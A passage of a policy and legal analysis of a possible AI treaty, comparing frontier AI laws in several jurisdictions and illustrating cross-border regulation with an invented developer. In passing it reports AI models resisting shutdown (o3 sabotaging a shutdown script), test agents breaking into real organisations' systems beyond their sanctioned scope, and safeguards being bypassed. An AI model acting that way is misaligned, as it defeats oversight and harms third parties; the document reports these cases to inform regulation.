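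Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States would more or less comply with a treaty, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties against American companies. In China, they argue, the Communist Party stands above the law and would make sure that Chinese developers did not comply. China is also behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the wars, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and with Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

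They also consider verification nearly impossible, partly because, as critics of the nuclear analogy object too, AI has countless uses and gives inspectors no stock of material to count. Existing controls already leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section with this evidence, which they edited.)

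Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as quickly as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs will last five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's warning about unequal compliance is worth taking seriously. A treaty that only democracies obeyed could leave them worse off, and the record under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that even well-meaning governments fall behind on their reporting. Dodge and Hochberg's argument about verification fits less well with their own proposal to keep chips from China. If the United States can track chips well enough to do that, inspectors could use much of the same information. If smugglers defeat the tracking, the American proposal fails too. Dodge and Hochberg could respond that denying chips is easier because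 it has to stop only most shipments, while treaty inspectors have to establish what the remaining chips are computing.

### The answer of treaty advocates

Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the compute-cap treaty, thinks governments can monitor an agreement because frontier AI depends on a large and visible industry. He wrote in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that one company in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. The data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists recently tracked the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Miotti wants a "trust but verify" system like those for nuclear weapons, with sanctions and export controls against countries that try to build superintelligence.

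Satellite images can show that a data centre exists but not whether it is training a forbidden model or running harmless chatbots, so inspectors could use the images only to decide where to look. Miotti also concedes that better algorithms and smaller chips may make monitoring impossible within a few years. His evidence is a stronger argument for acting soon than for expecting a treaty to last.

He responds to the problem of cheating by arguing that no country has an interest in building a system that could overpower its own security forces. If he is right, a government that secretly built superintelligence would endanger itself, and the comparison with the Treaty of Versailles fails, since the weapons Germany hid posed no such danger to Germany. But if governments could control such a system, they would have a strong reason to cheat, since the first to build it might gain an enormous advantage.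 Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that AI models might act to protect themselves, but still recommend going as fast as possible.

A duty to regulate is less vulnerable to cheating than a ban, because some of its requirements benefit a state that carries them out alone. If the United States made OpenAI and Anthropic protect their model weights against theft, Chinese spies would find it harder to steal them, whether or not China had similar rules. Monitoring for misuse also helps the country that requires it. Dodge and Hochberg mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. But a state that limits training alone may fall behind.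 A treaty could therefore require security, monitoring and incident warnings from the day a state joins, and make limits on training depend on whether inspectors can confirm that the other main AI powers are complying.

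## How far present national laws would meet the duty

Several governments already have laws on frontier AI, so a treaty that imposed a duty to regulate would demand far more change from some of them than from others. No treaty defines what such a law must contain, but the cases and drafts discussed so far suggest five tests:

- *Binding rules*: developers must follow the rules even if they have not agreed to them.
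- *Prevention*: the rules apply before any harm occurs.
- *Power to stop*: a public authority can halt a dangerous activity.
- *Incident reports*: developers must tell an authority about serious incidents by a deadline.
- *Harm abroad*: danger to people in other countries counts, as well as danger at home.

Binding rules matter most, because if a developer can withdraw from an arrangement whenever it likes, the government can carry out tests and inspections only as long as the developer agrees to them. The table assesses the rules as written in December 2026, not how well officials enforce them.

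| Jurisdiction | Binding rules | Prevention | Power to stop | Incident reports | Harm abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Voluntary testing | Partly, through export controls | No general duty | Only under criminal law |
| California | Yes | Partly: companies set their own limits | No | 15 days, for very grave incidents | Counts, but no duty to warn other countries |
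| New York (from January 2027) | Yes | As in California | Only a ban on operating unregistered | 72 hours | As in California |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market | Sales, but not training | Without undue delay | Largely not |
| China | Yes | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services | Cyber incidents, within hours | Largely not |
| United Kingdom | No frontier law | Voluntary testing | No general power | Some sectors only | No |

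### The American federal government

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Participating developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

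A developer could offer less than the maximum of thirty days, or nothing. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or permit requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as wider voluntary oversight for national security without licensing. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. Neither the order nor the accord would satisfy a treaty that adopted the seabed chamber's standard, under which a state cannot meet its duty merely by making an agreement with the company.

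The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal computer crime statute covers many computers abroad, so it protects foreigners to some extent. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and they can act only after the break-in.

The federal government has nevertheless shown that it can shut off a model quickly. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. According to Andrea Miotti's article in Persuasion, the government used export controls. Because these controls are designed to limit foreigners'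 access to technology rather than protect them from its dangers, it is doubtful that officials could use them to stop American staff from running an unsafe agent inside an American laboratory.

Congress may change this. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so without the president's signature they would need Republican votes.

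### California and New York

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The AGORA database reproduces it as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

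A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal risks, normally every three months.

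The act largely lets each developer decide what its framework says, including which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. A developer can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated this requirement by not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the state's attorney general can take such a claim to court.

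The penalty under California's SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, so a start-up that hid an incident would break the act without facing this fine. The act doesn't let officials halt a training run or a release. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

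New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as published on the state senate's website, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's act, but with a shorter reporting deadline. *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) gives victims no right to sue under the act.

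New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about their owners, offices and contacts. *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) does not make approval depend on whether the model is safe, although the requirement resembles a licence. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a frontier developer.

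Illinois has its own act, SB 315, and California passed further AI acts in 2026. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. This is plausible because a developer that has built a reporting system for California can use it elsewhere at little extra cost.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the five tests. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as carrying that risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model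 against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put models on the EU market.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

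The Act's duties are binding, but the details are in a voluntary code of practice. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that signing the code does not discharge a company's duty under the Act. Providers may use the code to demonstrate compliance, but only an official harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Commission has also lost its power to make a code generally valid across the EU. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, but may have to argue with the Commission about what each duty requires.

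The Act's other weakness is its focus on the EU market. It generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from sale but probably cannot stop a training run. The duty to reduce systemic risk concerns risks "at Union level". A safeguard in a model may also protect people outside the EU, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to act for them.

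### China and the United Kingdom

China has binding rules, mostly for AI services that the public can use. Under measures in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can order it to suspend the service. Much of the assessment concerns unlawful or politically unwelcome content, so it reveals little about whether an AI agent will break into computers. The measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

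Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have also had to report serious cyber incidents, generally within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than California's. But the rules grade incidents mainly by the harm they do in China, so a Chinese developer whose internal agent entered a foreign government's server might not have to report it. China therefore passes most of the tests for the dangers its government worries about, and does worst on harm abroad.

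Britain has no statute on frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute tests their models by agreement and cannot block a release. General laws cover some of what such a statute might. For example, a hospital trust must report a serious attack on its systems within 72 hours, but the developer whose agent carried out the attack has no matching duty. Schwab and colleagues found that Britain has rules on risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting only in particular sectors.

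The institute's own tests also carry a risk. Schwab and colleagues mention that in July 2026 the institute reported 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Because the institute is part of the British government, Britain would probably be directly responsible if one of its tests damaged a foreign network.

### Twenty middle powers

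Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but some influence over how others use the models. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills. They coded each provision under four headings: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

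The researchers found 101 relevant instruments. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions under at least three of the headings, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Only the EU had binding, economy-wide rules under all four. Japan and Kenya also had economy-wide provisions under all four headings, but none were binding law. South Africa had no relevant provisions. Only the EU and South Korea had binding duties in force that required AI providers across the economy to assess systemic risk. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required a developer to have its model evaluated.

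The results on the power to stop dangerous models are just as poor. Almost every body set up to evaluate models had no power to act on its findings, and fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment required anyone to share the result with a named authority. A British or Japanese official could learn that a model was dangerous and have no legal way to keep it off the market.

These figures describe written texts and don't show how states apply them. The study is a working paper, its sample is not representative, and it leaves out defence and national security. The researchers say they built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps to explain why the EU scores best. Counting provisions may also be misleading, since one strict licensing law would protect people better than ten strategies.

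For most of these 20 jurisdictions, a gap in the law would not necessarily breach the duty to regulate, since Peru or Switzerland cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The lack of a federal law in the United States matters far more. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close their own gaps before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. They also discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's contrary view that middle powers have little hope of constraining frontier developers and should concentrate on domestic use of AI. Both could be right, because a Swiss duty to report incidents would be useful in Switzerland even if it had no effect in California.

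### Whether the Medicare incident was reportable

OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare intrusion under SB 53. The act requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways, and none seems to fit:

- *Theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury.* The agent read files on an Australian server, and nobody interfered with OpenAI's weights.
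- *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The intrusion came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- *Loss of control that causes death or injury.* OpenAI may have lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt.
- *A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.* The agent got past the controls of Services Australia, and nothing made public shows that it deceived OpenAI.

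If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has an online portal for these reports that the public can also use (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August 2026, so the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August at the latest, two weeks before it emailed Australia. Australia might still not have learned of the incident. The act lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public records requests.

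The California acts of 2026 do not change this answer, because statutes there normally take effect the following 1 January. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI itself wants SB 53 strengthened to require monitoring, during training and evaluation, for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Monitoring could have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to document the intrusion. A duty to warn the third party would have to be added separately.

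Under the AI Act, the report would have gone to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. OpenAI could have objected that the agent was internal, and that the Act covers such an agent only if the underlying model was already on the EU market. It could also have objected that the intrusion was not a serious incident, which the Act defines as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Biometric Update reports that an Australian government review found the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, so the intrusion probably fell below this standard. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office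 could argue that the intrusion was such a breach, but the code would not require the Office to tell Australia.

Gomez and others, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found that neither law requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to qualify on their own. This matters because OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents of this type. A hundred small break-ins by the same company's agents are good evidence of a dangerous practice, but under either law each could go unreported.

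Reports also come too late for some dangers. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in November 2026 that releasing a sufficiently capable model makes the world more dangerous before anyone commits an offence or has an incident to report. He proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator and assess the risk before release, without needing a licence. This would help prevent harm, but the regulator could not stop a release unless another law gave it that power.

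### Internal law is no excuse

If the United States joined a treaty with these five requirements, it could not use a deadlocked Congress as an excuse for lacking a federal law. The Vienna Convention's rule against such excuses covers constitutions as well as statutes. The only exception is for defects in how the state consented to the treaty, for example if a minister signed it in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

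A federal state is also responsible under international law for the conduct of its constituent states. In 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German whom the authorities had not told of his right to consular help. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution while Germany's case was pending, and noted that Arizona's governor had to act in line with US international obligations. Arizona executed him the same day. In 2001 the Court held that the United States had breached the order.

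Under international law, a country can meet its duty through regulation at any level of government. If every American frontier developer were in California, a strong Californian law could in principle fulfil much of the national duty. But California's SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with the terms of a developer's contracts with the federal government. If the federal government overrode the state laws without replacing them, other countries could hold the United States responsible for the gap.

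The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate leader to oppose a frontier AI bill much like California's, which then failed there, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

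No federal attempt to override state AI laws in the past year was a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president alone cannot abolish state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Congress can override them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand. Technology companies want one national standard because 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. Either approach would satisfy a treaty if the federal minimum met the treaty's requirements.

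A president who signed an AI treaty would also need Congress to give it effect in domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce an International Court of Justice judgment against Texas, because the treaties behind it were not directly enforceable in American courts and President George W. Bush could not make them so by memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of international law. Some treaties make allowances for federations, such as the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets a federal state limit certain duties to fit its division of powers. The United States used this option. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need to prevent federal states from using it to limit their duties on licensing and incident reports.

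### Bond v. United States

Even after Congress passes a law, a court may read it narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond v. United States* (2014). The American statute defines a chemical weapon almost as broadly as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its plain words covered what Carol Anne Bond had done, which was to spread irritant chemicals to hurt her husband's lover, and a federal court had sentenced her to six years in prison.

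All nine justices agreed that Bond's conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that because the American constitution leaves most local crime to the states, the court should not assume that Congress had meant to turn an ordinary assault into a chemical weapons offence unless the statute clearly said so. Justice Antonin Scalia thought that the statute plainly covered her conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent. The majority avoided the constitutional question and so left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to pass laws needed to carry out a treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power.

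The ruling probably did not put the United States in breach of the convention, since Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond for assault. A narrow reading of an AI statute could do more damage. Suppose Congress copied a treaty's definition of a "serious incident" into a statute, and a developer's agent then broke into the computers of one small clinic in Ohio. The developer could cite *Bond* and argue that Congress had not meant to cover such a local event. If a court agreed, the company would have no federal duty to report the break-in. Other parties to the treaty could still complain that it required a report, because the United States is responsible under international law for its courts' decisions.

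The danger is smaller than in Bond's case because frontier developers sell their models across the country and abroad, and Congress can regulate that trade without relying on a treaty. Congress could reduce the danger further by stating in the statute that the duty to report applies to any unauthorised entry into a computer by a covered model, wherever the computer is and however little harm results.

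## Developers that operate in several countries

Many developers keep the people, offices and computers behind an AI model in different countries, but most national laws are written as if one government could reach them all. According to Biometric Update, a system built in one country, hosted in another and offered worldwide faces different rules in each. Several states may therefore regulate the same developer, but each can inspect only the part of the business in its own territory.

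### One developer in six states

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, has its legal seat and directors in Canada. It trains its models in Norway, employs its researchers in Britain and serves its customers from computers in Singapore. Before each release, a contractor in Japan tests whether the new model can carry out cyberattacks. During one test, a wrong setting leaves an AI agent connected to the internet. The agent mistakes the network of a hospital group in Kenya for part of the exercise, breaks in and disables the patient records. Surgeons in Nairobi have to cancel operations for three days.

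All six states have joined a treaty that requires each party to regulate everyone on its territory, as well as its own nationals and companies wherever they are. The table shows what this duty achieves under each connecting factor.

| Connecting factor | State that must act | What it can control | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality (legal seat) | Canada | Larkfield's directors, licence and Canadian records | Computers and staff abroad; subsidiaries with another nationality |
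| Territory (training) | Norway | The data centre, its chips and its electricity | The finished model, once Larkfield has copied it elsewhere |
| Territory (research) | Britain | The researchers and their offices | Computers abroad that the researchers operate remotely |
| Territory (service) | Singapore | The servers and the records of who used them | Internal models, and copies on servers in other countries |
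| Territory (testing) | Japan | The contractor's staff and test network | The model's design and earlier safety record |
| Territory and effects (harm) | Kenya | The hospital's own security, and any assets Larkfield has in Kenya | Everyone who could have prevented the break-in |
| Protection of vital interests | Kenya, if the attack threatens its security | Criminal charges under Kenyan law | Suspects who stay abroad |
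| Universality | No state, because the list of crimes includes no AI offence | Nothing | The whole case |

Canada has the broadest duty, but its inspectors may not enter the test laboratory without Japan's permission. Of the three states, Japan could most easily have prevented the accident, by requiring contractors to keep dangerous models off the internet, but its officials may never have heard of Larkfield. Kenya has the strongest reason to act but almost nothing it can regulate.

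If Britain prosecuted the researchers who ordered the test, it would have the same trouble proving intent and knowledge as Australia in the Medicare case. The law firm HSF Kramer considers the Computer Misuse Act 1990 untested on this point but expects fewer difficulties with a claim for damages against the organisation that deployed the agent.

### Moving to a lenient state

If Canada starts to require costly safety tests, Larkfield can found a company in a state that requires none and transfer its models and contracts there. Shipowners have used this method for a century. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and that state must supervise its safety and crew. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and that state but does not define the term. A separate treaty, negotiated in 1986, would have required the state's nationals to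 own part of the ship or make up part of its crew, but too few states ratified it for it to enter into force.

In the *Saiga* case (1999), Guinea argued that it could disregard the nationality of a tanker registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines because the ship had no genuine link to that country. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement of a genuine link is meant to make states supervise their ships better and does not let other states challenge a registration. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it for owners in other countries.

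The tanker *Prestige* was much like Larkfield. It flew the flag of the Bahamas, belonged to a Liberian company and had Greek managers, and an American classification society had certified it fit for service. In November 2002 it broke apart off north-western Spain and spilled about 60,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued the classification society in New York and lost in 2012 because it could not show that the society had been reckless.

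Countries with lenient registration rules can still have safe ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands usually do well in European port inspections, partly because shipowners avoid flags that attract extra checks. An open registry therefore has a reason to maintain standards if other states can raise costs for ships that fly a poorly rated flag.

An AI treaty should define the link it requires between a developer and its home state, for example by treating the state where managers take the main decisions as the home state, even if the company is registered elsewhere. The seabed chamber's worry about sponsorship "of convenience" would apply fully to a state that licensed developers for a fee and never visited them. A duty on the state where training takes place is harder to escape, because large data centres are harder to move than a legal seat. This holds at least while so few countries have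 enough chips and electricity. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at more than 75% and Europe's at 5%.

Some states may be lenient because they lack experts. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international body they propose could monitor companies directly for states that want this service. If Larkfield moved to a country with no AI engineers in its civil service, that country could use the service to meet its duty without building its own laboratory.

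### Subsidiaries

Larkfield could also stay in Canada and give its most dangerous work to a subsidiary in Singapore. *Barcelona Traction* (1970) concerned a company that was formed in Toronto, supplied electricity in Spain and belonged mostly to Belgians. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled that Belgium could not bring a claim on the shareholders' behalf over Spain's treatment of the company, because the company was Canadian. By the same logic, Larkfield's Singaporean subsidiary would not be a Canadian national, even if Larkfield owned every share.

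Canada can avoid this problem by regulating the parent company, Larkfield. It could forbid Larkfield to let any company it controls train a covered model without a licence, and demand the subsidiary's records from Larkfield's directors. Canada would have to define "control" more broadly than majority ownership, since a developer can dominate a partner through a contract or exclusive access to its models. If the directors in Canada refused to cooperate, Singapore would still have to enter the subsidiary's offices.

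### Rented computing power

A developer does not need its own data centre. If Norway limits training, Larkfield can rent chips in another country, and its staff can still run them from Britain. The deal might involve an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia and a Canadian customer. Malaysia has authority over the building, the United States over the cloud company and Canada over the customer, but none of the three governments necessarily knows what the chips are computing.

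The cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can roughly estimate how much computation the customer could do. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 chips would take about 97 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Few ordinary customers rent that much, so an official who saw the bill would have good reason to ask questions. Larkfield could make its training run harder to detect by renting through several front companies.

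The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. A treaty could require every state that hosts data centres to impose the same rule and to pass the reports to the customer's home state, since the host state may have no way to check a foreign developer's licence on its own.

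### Training split across countries

Three states might each require a licence for training that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If Larkfield trains one model with 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP and divides the work equally between them, each state sees only 8×10²⁴ FLOP and has no reason to intervene.

Engineers used to consider it impractical to train one model across distant sites, because chips in a training run exchange data constantly and long-distance connections are slow. Newer methods need far less exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a few hundred steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 this way on computers across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes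 about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so this run used about 6×10²² FLOP, a fifth of what GPT-3 needed. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well for frontier models.

The legal fix is to count all the computing that goes into a model, wherever it takes place, as the EU's AI Act does by using the cumulative amount. But a regulator in Norway cannot measure what happens in Singapore, so the developer has to declare the total and the home state has to compare it with the host states' figures. The same applies if Larkfield trains a model in Norway and teaches it to use hacking tools somewhere else.

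### Published weights

If Larkfield publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access to the model, which is the one control that every linked state could have used. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) contrasts this with models offered only as an online service, where the provider keeps that control. The article compares controls on AI with the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which failed once people everywhere could download it. Unlike encryption software, frontier models usually need data-centre hardware, so most people who download one cannot run it at full size. But governments and companies can, and the article adds that openly available models keep improving and often need less hardware.

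Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is fairly clearly liable, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is. Under EU guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

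The United States leaves this gap open in its own programme. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that officials told developers in August 2026 that the planned voluntary safety tests would exclude open-weight models. Publishing weights can, however, help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. HSF Kramer recounts that Hugging Face then used an open model on its own servers. A treaty can deal with the problem without banning publication, but it has to require that the decision on whether to publish a model's weights be made before their release.

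### The tests run by Irregular

Even if every state has enough power to regulate a developer, each may assume that another is doing so. Irregular, a security company with Israeli founders, tests models for several American developers. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached real systems during its tests. The companies informed the public separately, Google last.

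Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its models had been solving "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player must break into a practice system. In six runs, the models got into the computers of real organisations, three in total, and four of the six runs hit the same one, according to Anthropic's post as quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they treated the real computers as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

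Meta announced its own case on 5 August and attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Pardesi and Dey cite a report that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had altered another company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that a model had escaped from a sealed environment. Two days later, Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Constantin's dates are right, it had already told Google.

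One contractor's mistake therefore led to break-ins by several companies' models, and for weeks only the contractor could see the pattern. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 licenses companies that test models for others. In the Larkfield example, Japan could assume that Canada had approved the test, Canada could assume that Japan inspected laboratories in Japan, and Norway could assume that it was only supplying electricity.

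Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, each state answers for its own wrongful act even if others contributed to the same harm, so in principle no state could use the others' involvement as a defence. In practice, a vague treaty would still help states defend themselves, because Canada could argue that due diligence allowed it to rely on Japan. The treaty should therefore specify who checks a test network and who approves a test with reduced safeguards. HSF Kramer advises developers to settle the same points internally, since it regards testing itself as risky.

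### The AI Act outside the EU

The EU has done the most to close these gaps on its own, because its AI Act also binds foreign developers that sell in the EU. If Larkfield sells to a German insurer through its servers in Singapore, its European duties stay the same when it moves from Canada to a lenient state.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a general-purpose AI model there. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The representative, which might be a law firm in Dublin, checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents and keeps copies for ten years. It also answers requests from the European Commission's AI Office and cooperates with investigations. If it has reason to think that the developer is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

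This gives officials someone to question and documents they can obtain, but the chips, weights and researchers are still out of their reach. The act's fines for general-purpose models also fall on the developer, not the representative. If Larkfield ignored a fine, the Commission could restrict sales in the EU, but it would need help from Canadian courts to collect money in Toronto.

European privacy regulators have had trouble enforcing their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company with no office in the EU that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, but Clearview argued that EU law did not apply to it. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it was obeying the first decision. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and began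 to examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

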